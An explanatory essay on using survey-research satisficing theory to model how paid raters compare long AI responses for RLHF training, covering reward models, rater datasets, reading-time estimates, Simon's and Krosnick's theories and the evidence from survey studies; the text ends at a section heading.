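# Satisficing theory from survey research as a model of how paid raters compare long AI responses

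## What does a rater have to do to compare two long responses?

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Survey researchers use the idea to explain poor answers to questionnaires. Careful answers take effort, so many respondents settle for adequate ones. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pay people to do a task much like answering a questionnaire: reading two responses to the same prompt and saying which is better. If these raters also settle for adequate answers, their shortcuts will affect the data used to train the models.

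A judgment of this kind is a preference comparison, and it is used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a formula that its designers wrote, the reward function, scores each attempt. For many goals, nobody can write that formula. In 2011, two groups of researchers independently proposed inferring the goal from people's comparisons instead, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). This approach suits language models because telling a good response from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

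### From choices to scores

Raters cannot judge every response a model produces during training, so developers use a limited number of comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers.

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

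P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%, by two points 88%, and by three points 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

Training infers the scores from the raters' choices. For each pair in the data, the training program computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose A leads by one point. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31, and the program widens the lead slightly. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the program narrows the lead by a larger amount. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model comes to produce scores that make the raters' choices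 as probable as it can.

The formula uses probabilities because raters sometimes pick the worse response. It has no term for how a rater reached the choice, so a choice made in ten seconds affects the scores as much as one made in ten minutes. Some of what raters do report is also discarded. Lambert notes that developers have collected choices on scales with as many as eight points and then reduced them to "A" or "B" for training. A choice also records only that the rater thought one response was better than the other, and both may contain errors.

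### Two documented jobs

Little is publicly known about how companies collect these judgments. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors, but the balance between human and AI-generated judgments in the latest models is unknown. Two recent datasets are documented well enough to show what the work is like.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta and elsewhere collected the Community Alignment dataset in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025. A data-labelling vendor hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. A rater saw a prompt with four candidate responses, chose a favourite, typed a follow-up and chose again, for two to four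 rounds. The median rater completed 26 such conversations, or 67 comparisons. The researchers told raters to go by their own opinion and ignore what "the company or others might value". They also told raters to take their time, read each response carefully and scroll all the way down, and reminded them that the page had two scrollbars.

Every rater first completed ten training tasks. About 9% of these were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. In one example, the prompt requests an essay for a school science project, and the three wrong responses are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Raters who failed twice could not continue. Later, raters had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors read a sample of the explanations. Over the whole project, Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks. A rater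 could pass an attention test like the essay example by reading only the first line of each response, so such tests detect people who read nothing but cannot distinguish a rater who reads half of each response from one who reads it all.

Community Alignment is limited as a guide to long comparisons because its designers had the model keep its default responses short. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. It contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the raters. People with a relevant degree compared responses on science subjects, and people with experience as software engineers compared code. Wang and colleagues give no hourly pay figures, but Scale AI set pay by project, skill and local living costs, and Translated's active raters earn at least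 their local minimum wage.

Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, a rater scores each response from 1 to 5 on five axes, including correctness and clarity, and writes 50 to 250 words per response explaining its helpfulness score. The rater then compares the two responses on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. The scale has no midpoint, but a rater may declare that neither response is valid. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use a chatbot. Three to five people judge each pair. Wang and colleagues keep the three judgments that are closest to each other and discard the pair if even those differ too much.

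Smaller research projects often recruit from online panels and pay less. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle personal information, 599 people on the recruitment site Prolific each judged six pairs of responses for £10 an hour.

### The four steps of answering a question

Survey researchers have a standard account of how people answer questions about attitudes. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides the process into four steps. One example is the question of whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to obtain a legal abortion. To answer it, respondents first interpret the question and work out which attitude it concerns. Second, they retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory. Third, they form a judgment, which may require them to place each belief on a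 dimension such as favourable to unfavourable, weigh it by its importance and combine the results, perhaps by a rough average. Last, they select one of the answers on offer, and they may edit it to fit their earlier answers or to sound acceptable.

On this account, respondents retrieve only a sample of their beliefs about an issue such as abortion, and the beliefs that come to mind most easily have a disproportionate influence. Respondents with a firm opinion may skip most of this work, because they can retrieve an overall judgment they have already formed ("I'm against it") and report that.

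A rater's work has the same four parts. Suppose a prompt asks why a cellar wall is damp and what to do about it, and the rater has two long responses to compare.

The rater has to interpret both the prompt and what "better" means. The rater has to notice that the writer wants a diagnosis as well as a repair. If the prompt comes at the end of a conversation, the rater has to read the conversation too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, these earlier exchanges average about 2,600 characters, which is longer than the average response. Community Alignment raters judged "better" by their own taste, whereas HelpSteer3 raters used written definitions of qualities such as correctness and clarity.

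In the second step, a survey respondent searches memory, but a rater has to read, because most of what the rater needs is on the screen. Reading also leaves more to work out than retrieval does. If one response attributes the damp to condensation and the other to a leaking drain, the rater still has to find out which diagnosis fits the facts in the prompt, and whether the chemical treatment in the fourth paragraph of one response works at all. A rater who knows about buildings can draw on memory, but anyone else has to search the web or take the response on trust. Hardly any rater will already have a verdict in memory, because the two texts are new.

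In the judgment step, the rater weighs merits and faults of different kinds. One response may be right about the cause but vague about the remedy, while the other is clear throughout but wrong on one point. The rater has to weigh both texts and remember the first while reading the second. To ease this load, *PrivacyAlign* showed raters an AI-generated list of the information that each response contained or lacked. The list appeared only after raters had entered a first choice and an explanation, so that it would not steer their initial judgment.

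Selection is the quickest step, but it can still alter the result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, so a rater who finds two responses equally good can say so. On the HelpSteer3 scale, the same rater has to favor one. Raters may also edit their verdicts to fit what they think the employer wants. Wang and colleagues found that raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from Translated more often chose "slightly better". They suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, openly or not, to give firmer verdicts. But Translated's raters may have had easier prompts, with less difference between the responses, which would explain the pattern equally well.

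### How long the reading takes

Because the rater's material is on the screen, we can estimate how much time the second step needs. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that textbooks had long repeated.

Reading two 800-word responses once takes nearly seven minutes at an average speed of about 240 words a minute. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the time ranges from just over five minutes to just over nine. Older adults and people who read English as a second language are slower. These estimates exclude the prompt, any earlier conversation, rereading and fact-checking. At the average speed, a rater could read fewer than nine such pairs in an hour, and reading one pair once would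 cost about $3 in wages at the lowest Community Alignment rate and about $10 at the highest.

Eight hundred words is long for a response but not extraordinary. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations with AI assistants, the median response has about 561 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 420 words. The longest responses exceed 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. HelpSteer3 responses are shorter, averaging 1,695 characters, or under 300 words. Reading a typical HelpSteer3 pair takes two or three minutes, so the seven-minute estimate applies to the longer comparisons.

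Direct timings of raters are rarer than timings of readers. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged how long raters spent on pairs of long responses to deliberately hard questions. A simple choice between the two took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes. The close match with the calculation is partly luck, since only four raters took part, they also had a source document to skim, and their time included thinking as well as reading. Still, the figure suggests that a careful comparison takes minutes rather than seconds. When the raters also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, about ten per pair, and ticked reasons for each, the average rose only to 455 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues take the small increase as a sign that the choice alone demanded most of the effort.

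A rater can get through the same pair much faster without really reading it. Brysbaert cites an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning, which means looking through a text for particular words. At that speed, 1,600 words take about two and a half minutes. Looking only at the headings and first paragraphs takes less time, and the choice that reaches the reward model looks the same as one made after a full reading.

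The survey researchers Tourangeau and Rasinski expected respondents to carry out the four steps superficially, because people have little interest in most surveys and little time to answer. They thought that uninvolved respondents might consult almost none of their beliefs and rely on cues in the situation instead. Jon Krosnick later developed such observations into a theory of satisficing, which distinguishes respondents who do every step carelessly from those who skip steps. Raters have a longer task than answering most survey questions, and they are paid and have their work checked. If they cut the work short, can we use the theory to predict when and how?

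## What did Simon and Krosnick mean by satisficing?

Krosnick took the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who used it to explain how people choose when they have no means of finding the best option. Krosnick used it to explain why people give poor answers to questions that they could answer better with more thought. A rater comparing two long responses may be in either situation, or both.

### Simon's house seller

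Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon explained that this would require a person to know every outcome each option might lead to, put a value on each outcome and rank the values consistently. If the outcomes were uncertain, the person might also need their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can do, such computations in any complex choice. He proposed simpler procedures that fit the information and mental capacity people actually have.

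In the standard theory, the pay-off from an outcome s is a number V(s) that can take many values. Simon let V(s) take only two values, 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. His example is a house seller who regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory and any lower price as unsatisfactory. That $15,000 boundary is the seller's aspiration level, a term from psychology.

A rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, yet V is 1 for both. Simon had two main replies to this obvious objection. The first was that sellers often receive offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before they hear the next, so a seller who turns down $16,000 gets only the chance of a better offer later. The second was that extra money may matter less and less as the price goes up. If so, a function with only two values can fairly approximate what the seller wants.

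With this pay-off function, the seller can consider offers in the order they arrive and accept the first satisfactory one. Simon observed that a chess player who finds a move that forces checkmate similarly tends to play it without looking for another. The seller's choice is easier to predict because offers arrive in a definite order. To predict which of two winning moves a chess player will choose, we would have to know which one the player examines first.

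Chess also shows how much work the procedure can save. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 ways. He tried a satisficing method on two positions. The player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, examines the opponent's possible replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils the win. With this method, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each position.

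Many choices involve several qualities with no common measure. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much salary would make up for a bad climate. Simon proposed setting a separate aspiration level for each quality. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are a job's values for salary, climate and prestige, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the corresponding aspiration levels, the job is satisfactory when V₁ ≥ k₁, V₂ ≥ k₂ and V₃ ≥ k₃. A rater could judge a model response the same way, by asking whether it is correct enough and clear enough, without deciding how much clarity would make up for an error.

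According to Simon, people raise their aspiration levels when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when such options are hard to find. A seller who hears only low offers will eventually lower the price until somebody will pay it, though a more persistent seller might keep the price and look for more buyers. Simon called his principle vague, and later readers have interpreted it differently. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, suggest that several offers just below the seller's price would lead the seller to raise it. By Simon's wording, a seller who has found nothing satisfactory should lower it.

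Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). It doesn't appear in his 1955 paper. In the 1956 paper, he showed that an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by satisficing, as long as its strategy suited its surroundings.

### When satisficing works well

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon showed that a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can calculate the best price to hold out for each day, working backward from the last. To see how much a satisficer loses, suppose a seller has three days. One buyer comes each day and offers $12,000, $14,000, $16,000, $18,000 or $20,000, all equally likely, and no buyer comes back.

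On the third day the seller has to take whatever comes, which is $16,000 on average. On the second day, therefore, the seller should accept only offers above $16,000. There is a 40% chance of such an offer, and these offers average $19,000. In the other 60% of cases the seller waits for the third day. A seller who reaches the second day can thus expect

0.4 × $19,000 + 0.6 × $16,000 = $17,200

On the first day, the seller should accept only offers above $17,200. The chance of getting one is again 40%, so the whole plan brings in an average of 0.4 × $19,000 + 0.6 × $17,200, or $17,920.

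A satisficing seller accepts any offer over $15,000 on the first day, lowers the aspiration level to $13,000 on the second, and takes whatever is offered on the third, without doing any of this arithmetic. The average result is $17,520, only $400 less than the best possible plan yields.

Now suppose the market has fallen and every offer is $4,000 lower, but neither seller knows it. The calculating seller holds out for more than $17,200 and then for more than $16,000. No buyer offers that much, so the seller takes the third day's offer, which averages $12,000. The satisficing seller, using the same levels as before, gets $13,760 on average. The calculating seller does worse because the calculation relied on outdated probabilities. A calculating seller who noticed the low offers and revised those probabilities would average more than $12,000.

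Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than 60 years of research on satisficing and found two separate traditions, which correspond roughly to these two markets. One studies decisions under risk, where people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Optimizing is the proper standard for these decisions, and satisficing usually does worse. The other studies decisions under uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen, and problems such as chess, which have too many possibilities to work through. Nobody can identify the best option in these cases, and a simple satisficing rule can do better than a complex method.

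The division has exceptions, because the best method under risk is sometimes a satisficing rule. In a well-known puzzle, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best. The employer is most likely to succeed by rejecting the first 37% and then hiring the first candidate who is better than everyone so far. The best candidate in that first group serves as the aspiration level.

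For uncertainty, Artinger and colleagues cite a study of used-car dealers who sell online. Almost all started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. As a result, two nearly identical cars at one dealership could have different prices because one had been there longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors waited less time before each cut, which makes sense because a dealer there can find out sooner that a price is too high.

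A laboratory experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, also covered in the review, is closer to a rater's work because evaluating each option took effort. Participants had to work out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers. They went through the options one by one, switched whenever they found a better one, and stopped when they reached one that exceeded their aspiration level.

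Raters mostly face uncertainty, since they don't know how likely an unread paragraph is to contain a serious error or what kind of error it might be. So leaving something unread is not always a mistake. A rater who skips the polite opening of each response may choose just as accurately as one who reads it.

However, satisficing worked for the car dealers partly because they got feedback from the market. If a dealer set the price too high, the car didn't sell. A rater who misses a false statement in the fourth paragraph usually doesn't find out, so has no reason to read more carefully next time. Test questions with known answers provide some correction, but only for the errors they can detect.

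### Krosnick's respondent

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied Simon's idea to surveys. They noted that surveys demand a lot of mental work for little apparent reward. An interviewer may ask how many times a person saw a doctor last year, then ask for thoughtful opinions on one political controversy after another. Some people enjoy expressing themselves or like to help, but Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many have had enough after a few questions. They expected satisficing to be most common on difficult questions, among people with weaker cognitive skills, and toward the end of an interview.

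Krosnick developed the idea of satisficing into a general theory in a 1991 article in *Applied Cognitive Psychology* and restated it in *Survey Research* (1999). He based the theory on the four steps of answering that Tourangeau and Rasinski described. A respondent who carries out all four steps thoroughly and without bias is optimizing. In weak satisficing, the respondent still carries out all four, but thinks less about what the question means, searches memory less fully, combines the results carelessly and selects an answer imprecisely.

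In strong satisficing, the respondent interprets the question superficially, skips retrieval and judgment, and picks an answer that the interviewer will probably find reasonable. The question's wording may suggest an answer that is easy to choose and, if necessary, to defend. Without such a cue, the respondent may choose arbitrarily. Optimizing and strong satisficing are ends of a continuum, and most careless answering falls between them.

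An interviewer might ask whether a city should spend more, less or the same on buses. An optimizing respondent might think about the routes they use, what their neighbours need and what the city can afford. A weak satisficer might remember one late bus and say "more". A strong satisficer might say "the same" without thinking about buses.

Krosnick linked six answering behaviours to satisficing. In *Satisficing in Surveys*, a systematic review of the later research, Roberts and colleagues (2019) list which behaviours he assigned to each form of satisficing.

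| Behaviour | Form | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first acceptable answer | Weak | Takes the first reasonable item on a list without properly considering the others |
| Acquiescence | Weak | Agrees with a statement regardless of its content |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | Picks "keep things the same" on a question about changing a policy |
| Non-differentiation | Strong | Gives every item in a set the same rating |
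| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Declines to give an opinion instead of working one out |
| Mental coin-flipping | Strong | Picks an answer at random |

Choosing the first acceptable answer is the behaviour closest to Simon's rule, and Krosnick explained how it happens. Researchers usually offer only answers that make sense, and people tend to look for reasons in favour of whatever option they are considering, so they will probably find a reason to accept the first one. Some stop there. Others read on but give the later answers less attention, because they are more tired and still thinking about the earlier ones. Both patterns give an advantage to answers near the top of a printed list.

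If an interviewer reads the list aloud, respondents tend to favor answers near the end instead. Each new answer interrupts their thinking about the one before, and they have the most time to think about the last. Raters read from a screen, so the explanation for printed lists applies to them, and it implies a bias toward whichever response they read first.

Krosnick and Alwin's 1987 paper was mainly about non-differentiation. They studied a question about how important it is for a child to have each of thirteen qualities, such as honesty and good manners. All thirteen are desirable, so a respondent who wants to save effort can rate them all extremely important. But a respondent might also give thirteen equal ratings after careful thought, or say "don't know" after searching memory and finding nothing. Krosnick defined satisficing by the respondent's thought process, which researchers usually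 can't observe because they see only the answer.

### What makes satisficing more likely

Krosnick named three factors that affect satisficing: the difficulty of the task and the respondent's ability and motivation. Difficulty depends on how hard it is to understand the question and the possible answers, and on how much information the respondent has to retrieve and combine. Distractions and an interviewer who reads too fast also make the task harder. People have more ability, in Krosnick's sense, if they are good at complex thinking, have often thought about the topic or already hold an opinion on it.

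Motivation depends partly on how much the respondent enjoys thinking, a trait psychologists call the need for cognition. It also depends on whether the topic matters to them, whether they believe the survey will do any good, how the interviewer behaves and how tired they are.

Most of these factors have counterparts in a rater's work. Long responses with many factual claims increase difficulty. A degree in the subject increases ability, though a rater rarely has a ready-made opinion to draw on. Fatigue builds up over a shift as it does over an interview. Krosnick's list of motives doesn't include pay, which is the main reason most raters do the work.

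Task difficulty and rater ability are hard to separate. A response about enzyme chemistry is difficult for a historian but fairly easy for a biochemist. If we measure difficulty by asking raters how hard they found a pair, their answers will also reflect their ability. To separate the two, we would have to measure difficulty from the text alone, for example by its length or number of claims.

### Krosnick's formula

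Roberts and colleagues give the theory in the form of an equation:

P(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

Here P is the probability that a respondent satisfices, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights for the three factors. Krosnick said the factors' effects might add up, but he thought it more likely that they multiply.

To see what multiplication implies, suppose we score each factor from 1 to 10 and set all the weights to 1. Two respondents both have an ability of 5, but one has a motivation of 8 and the other 2.

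| | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation 8 | 2/40 = 5% | 4/40 = 10% | 5 points |
| Motivation 2 | 2/10 = 20% | 4/10 = 40% | 20 points |

The same increase in difficulty adds four times as much satisficing for the person with low motivation. If difficulty and motivation had additive effects, the increase would be the same for both people. Applied to raters, the formula implies that longer responses harm bored raters' judgments a lot but keen raters' judgments only a little.

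The most obvious of the formula's several faults is that it can give probabilities above 100%. If a task has a difficulty of 8 and the person doing it has an ability of 2 and a motivation of 2, the formula gives a probability of 8/4, or 200%.

We could repair this by treating the ratio as odds. If R is the ratio, the probability becomes R / (1 + R), which always stays below 1. In the example above, the probability then rises from 4.8% to 9.1% for the motivated respondent and from 16.7% to 28.6% for the unmotivated one. Difficulty still matters more when motivation is low, though the contrast is weaker.

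The repair also changes the prediction for people who are already likely to satisfice. Suppose both respondents have an ability of only 1. When difficulty rises from 2 to 4, the probability of satisficing rises from 50% to 67% for a respondent with a motivation of 2, and from 67% to 80% for one with a motivation of 1. Now the less motivated person shows the smaller increase, because their probability was already closer to 100%. A study of very bored raters might therefore find that length makes little difference, which would be evidence against the original formula but not the repaired one.

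Another problem is that motivation and ability have no natural units. Doubling every motivation score would do no harm, because we could adjust the weight to compensate, but adding or subtracting a constant changes the formula's predictions. Suppose one researcher scores motivation from 1 to 10 and another scores the same people from 0 to 9, so that respondents who scored 8 and 2 now score 7 and 1. On the first scale, the unmotivated person is four times as likely to satisfice as the motivated one, and on the second, seven times as likely, although neither person has changed. The formula is also undefined for anyone who scores 0, because it would require dividing by zero.

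The formula only multiplies and divides, so the weights affect the result only through the single number a₁ / (a₂ × a₃). Doubling the weight on ability has the same effect as doubling the weight on motivation, so no data could tell us which of the two matters more. A formula that allowed one factor to matter more than another would need exponents, such as motivation squared.

The formula also gives a single probability of satisficing, whereas the theory describes a continuum of degrees. Two raters can each have a 40% chance of satisficing, but one may satisfice by skimming the last paragraph of each response and the other by choosing without reading.

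Finally, the ratio has no derivation. Krosnick's reasoning supports the claims that harder tasks lead to more satisficing and that higher ability and higher motivation each lead to less. Many formulas fit these claims, and the reasoning gives no grounds for picking this one. In *The Shirking Model*, VanBeselaere (2004) wrote that the field still lacked a unifying formal theory of how respondents behave, and set out to derive one from the benefits and drawbacks of effort. Krosnick's formula is best read as shorthand for the three claims above and a guess that the factors reinforce one another.

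### From searching to thinking

Krosnick kept Simon's word and the idea of settling for less than the best, but he changed what the person saves by settling. Simon's house seller knows immediately what an offer is worth, and saves time by not waiting for more offers. Krosnick's respondent has all the possible answers from the start, and saves effort by cutting short the thinking needed to work out which one is right.

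The chess player comes somewhere between the two. He can see all the legal moves on the board but has to work out where each one leads. Simon's paper therefore covers people who save effort by examining their options less fully. But his player doesn't stop until a move looks good, whereas Krosnick's strong satisficer may stop without evaluating anything.

The standard of acceptability also differs. The seller's aspiration level applies to money the seller will receive, so a seller who sets it too low loses money. A respondent's answer only has to seem reasonable to an interviewer, and a poor one usually has no consequences for the respondent. Mental coin-flipping doesn't require an aspiration level. Krosnick did not include a rule for how the standard changes with experience, although his point about fatigue suggests that it falls as an interview goes on.

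Simon and Krosnick also differed on whether satisficing is a failing. Simon thought it reasonable to settle for a good option because the best one was usually out of reach. Artinger and colleagues note that he later insisted that "bounded rationality is not irrationality". Krosnick thought respondents could give a careful answer and that satisficing damaged the data.

Raters can fit either description. A rater who misses an error they could have spotted by reading to the end fits Krosnick's account. Someone who reads every word of a response about a chemical treatment for damp walls and still can't tell whether the treatment works is closer to Simon's, and rereading it more carefully won't help them.

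Simon's search rule doesn't fit the typical comparison well, though, because there are only two responses to search. A rater who followed it strictly would read response A, find it acceptable and choose it without looking at response B. Some raters may do this. But the task is to say which response is better, and Simon's two-valued pay-off function cannot settle that when both are acceptable, just as it cannot rank $16,000 against $25,000. His reply about offers that arrive one at a time doesn't apply, because both responses are on the screen together. The rule fits better in a job like Community Alignment, where raters had four responses to choose from and could have read until they came to one they liked.

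With only two responses, a rater saves more effort by examining both less thoroughly, as Krosnick's respondent does. In the earlier example of the damp cellar wall, an optimizing rater reads both responses in full, works out which diagnosis fits the facts in the prompt and checks whether the remedies would work. A weak satisficer reads both quickly, notices that one is vague about the remedy and chooses the other. A strong satisficer picks the response with more headings.

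The line between weak and strong satisficing is less clear for raters than for survey respondents, because reading replaces most of the retrieval step and a rater can read any fraction of a text. A rater who reads only the first paragraph of each response has partly done that step, so by Krosnick's definition this is weak satisficing, even if the error that should have decided the comparison is in the fourth paragraph.

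## How well has the theory predicted survey answers?

Krosnick's theory predicts that people satisfice more when a question is harder or they have less ability or motivation, and that these factors reinforce one another. In 2019, Roberts and colleagues reviewed nearly three decades of studies relevant to both predictions.

### The 141 articles

A review of research on satisficing in surveys covered English-language journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that referred to the idea or cited the papers that introduced the theory. Of the 951 articles found, the reviewers dropped 544 whose main subject was something other than survey methods, 55 that had no data and 207 that mentioned satisficing only in passing. After a few smaller exclusions, 141 were left. Each compared the quality of answers between groups who should differ in how much they satisfice, such as people who answered an easy or a hard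 version of a question. In 92 of the 141, researchers ran an experiment that gave different versions of a questionnaire to different respondents.

Roberts and colleagues first counted main effects, each the effect of one factor by itself. By convention, an effect is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

| Factor | Articles that studied it | Articles with a significant main effect | Share |
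|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 78 | 58 | 74% |
| Motivation | 57 | 39 | 68% |
| Ability | 64 | 39 | 61% |

Thirty-two of the 141 articles, or 23%, reported no significant main effect of any factor.

These shares are well above 5%, but they probably overstate the support for the theory. An article counts as a success if any of its tests was significant, and a researcher who runs ten independent tests of a factor with no effect has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Journals also tend to publish significant findings more readily than null ones, a risk that Roberts and colleagues acknowledge. And the table doesn't separate effects in the predicted direction from those in the opposite one.

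They counted direction separately for each kind of answering behaviour. The first four rows below come from Krosnick's list, and the others are measures that later researchers added.

| Behaviour | Articles | With an effect as predicted | With an opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an answer for its place in the list | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Non-differentiation | 37 | 15 | 12 |
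| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Leaving a question blank | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| Choosing the middle of a rating scale | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Pace of answering | 20 | 10 | 8 |

If the theory had no predictive power, significant effects would support and contradict it about equally often, like heads and tails in tosses of a fair coin. Twenty-eight tosses give 22 or more heads only about once in 540 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the results on answer order. The results on "don't know" answers are almost as lopsided. But 27 tosses give 15 or more heads about a third of the time, and 14 tosses give eight or more about 40% of the time, so chance could easily have produced the results on non-differentiation and acquiescence.

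Roberts and colleagues suggest that these cases have other causes. People and cultures differ in how readily they agree with statements, for reasons unrelated to effort. Researchers also measure the same behaviour in different ways, which may explain some of the conflicting results.

The counts also depend on the reviewers' judgments about what each study measured. Two reviewers independently classified 23% of the articles. They agreed 67% of the time on whether a study had measured motivation. Random classification with the same share of articles in each category would have produced about 49% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore 0.35 for motivation. It was 0.46 for difficulty and 0.70 for ability.

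Ability was easier to recognise because most researchers measured it by education. Studies of motivation used measures ranging from topic importance to interview length. Many other studies compared, for example, web and telephone surveys without stating which factor was supposed to differ. The lead author settled the disagreements, but only one reviewer had classified each of the remaining articles, so the figure of 39 out of 57 for motivation is approximate.

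### Two options over the telephone

Survey questions with two possible answers, such as whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country, are the most like preference comparisons. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments with such questions from 149 telephone surveys that the Gallup Organization ran between 1995 and 2000. The average experiment had 853 respondents. A random half heard the two options in one order, and the rest heard them in reverse. Random assignment gives the halves similar opinions on average, so if respondents consistently choose options more often when interviewers read them last, the order must be the cause.

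On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points from coming last. An effect of about that size would appear if 2% of respondents always picked the last option they heard and the other 98% gave the same answer in either order. The true share of respondents influenced by order may be larger, because each person who always picks the first option cancels out one who always picks the last. This measure also doesn't detect respondents who choose at random.

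The order effect varied much as the theory predicts. It was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had finished but not gone to college, and 0.6 among those with at least some college. Holbrook and colleagues measured question difficulty with an index from 0 to 1 that combined the number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word. A rise of 0.1 on this index added about 1.8 points to the order effect. The effect was also 1.9 points larger when the options were complete sentences than when they were single words.

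Fatigue also seemed to matter. Each earlier question in the survey added 0.03 points, or 1.8 points after 60 questions. But Holbrook and colleagues found no such trend among the 285 experiments that came after 20 or fewer questions. An earlier study of Gallup experiments, all of which came after 20 or fewer questions, had also found none. A researcher who looked only at the start of a rater's shift might miss fatigue for the same reason.

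Only 19% of these 548 experiments showed a significant advantage for the last option. With about 427 people hearing each order and opinion evenly split, the difference has to reach nearly seven points to be significant, so most experiments will miss a real effect of two points. A reviewer who simply counted significant results might have concluded that order rarely matters. Some of the 32 articles in which Roberts and colleagues found no significant main effect may have missed real effects for the same reason.

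A small order effect doesn't prove that people answered carefully, either. Some of the Gallup questions opened with a complete sentence, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?", before listing the options. Their order effects were about 1.5 points smaller than those of questions beginning "Which of the following". Respondents may have started thinking during the interviewer's pause after the opening sentence. But Holbrook and colleagues pointed out that just as many people may have satisficed on these questions, with some favouring the first option and others the last.

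Order effects can also occur among respondents who are trying hard. People remember best what they have just heard, which would help the last option.

### Thirteen good qualities

Non-differentiation is harder to interpret than order effects. Krosnick and Alwin used data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults. Interviewers asked a random third of the sample, 468 people, to rate thirteen qualities of a child. About 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and 42% gave at least nine the same rating.

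Krosnick and Alwin measured differentiation by the variance of each person's ratings, which is larger when the ratings are more spread out. The average variance rose steadily with education, from 0.32 among people who had not finished high school to 0.63 among college graduates, as the theory predicts if education reflects ability. But the correlation was weak (0.25), so education accounted for only about 6% of the differences between people.

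Krosnick and Alwin's prediction about motivation failed. They expected parents to take more trouble over the ratings because parents should care more than other people about what children ought to be like. Parents' ratings were no more spread out than other people's, and they were slightly less differentiated on an alternative measure. Krosnick and Alwin suggested that being a parent may be a crude measure of interest in the topic, but they also allowed that interest may not affect satisficing.

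Krosnick and Alwin then tested whether non-differentiation had distorted the survey's findings. In earlier studies that asked people to rank such qualities, those who ranked conformity high tended to rank self-direction low. In the ratings, the correlation between the two was only −0.12. It strengthened to −0.47 when Krosnick and Alwin dropped everyone who had given the same rating to eight or more qualities. They took the closer match with the rankings as a sign that satisficers' answers had hidden the true pattern.

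That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because dropping everyone who rated obedience and curiosity alike can itself create a negative correlation. Even if the two ratings were unrelated, the people left would mainly be those who rated one high and the other low.

Krosnick and Alwin conceded that they could only speculate about how much of the pattern came from sincere ratings. Sincere ratings could also explain the link with education, if people with less schooling see less difference in importance between good manners and honesty.

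### No opinion, or no effort?

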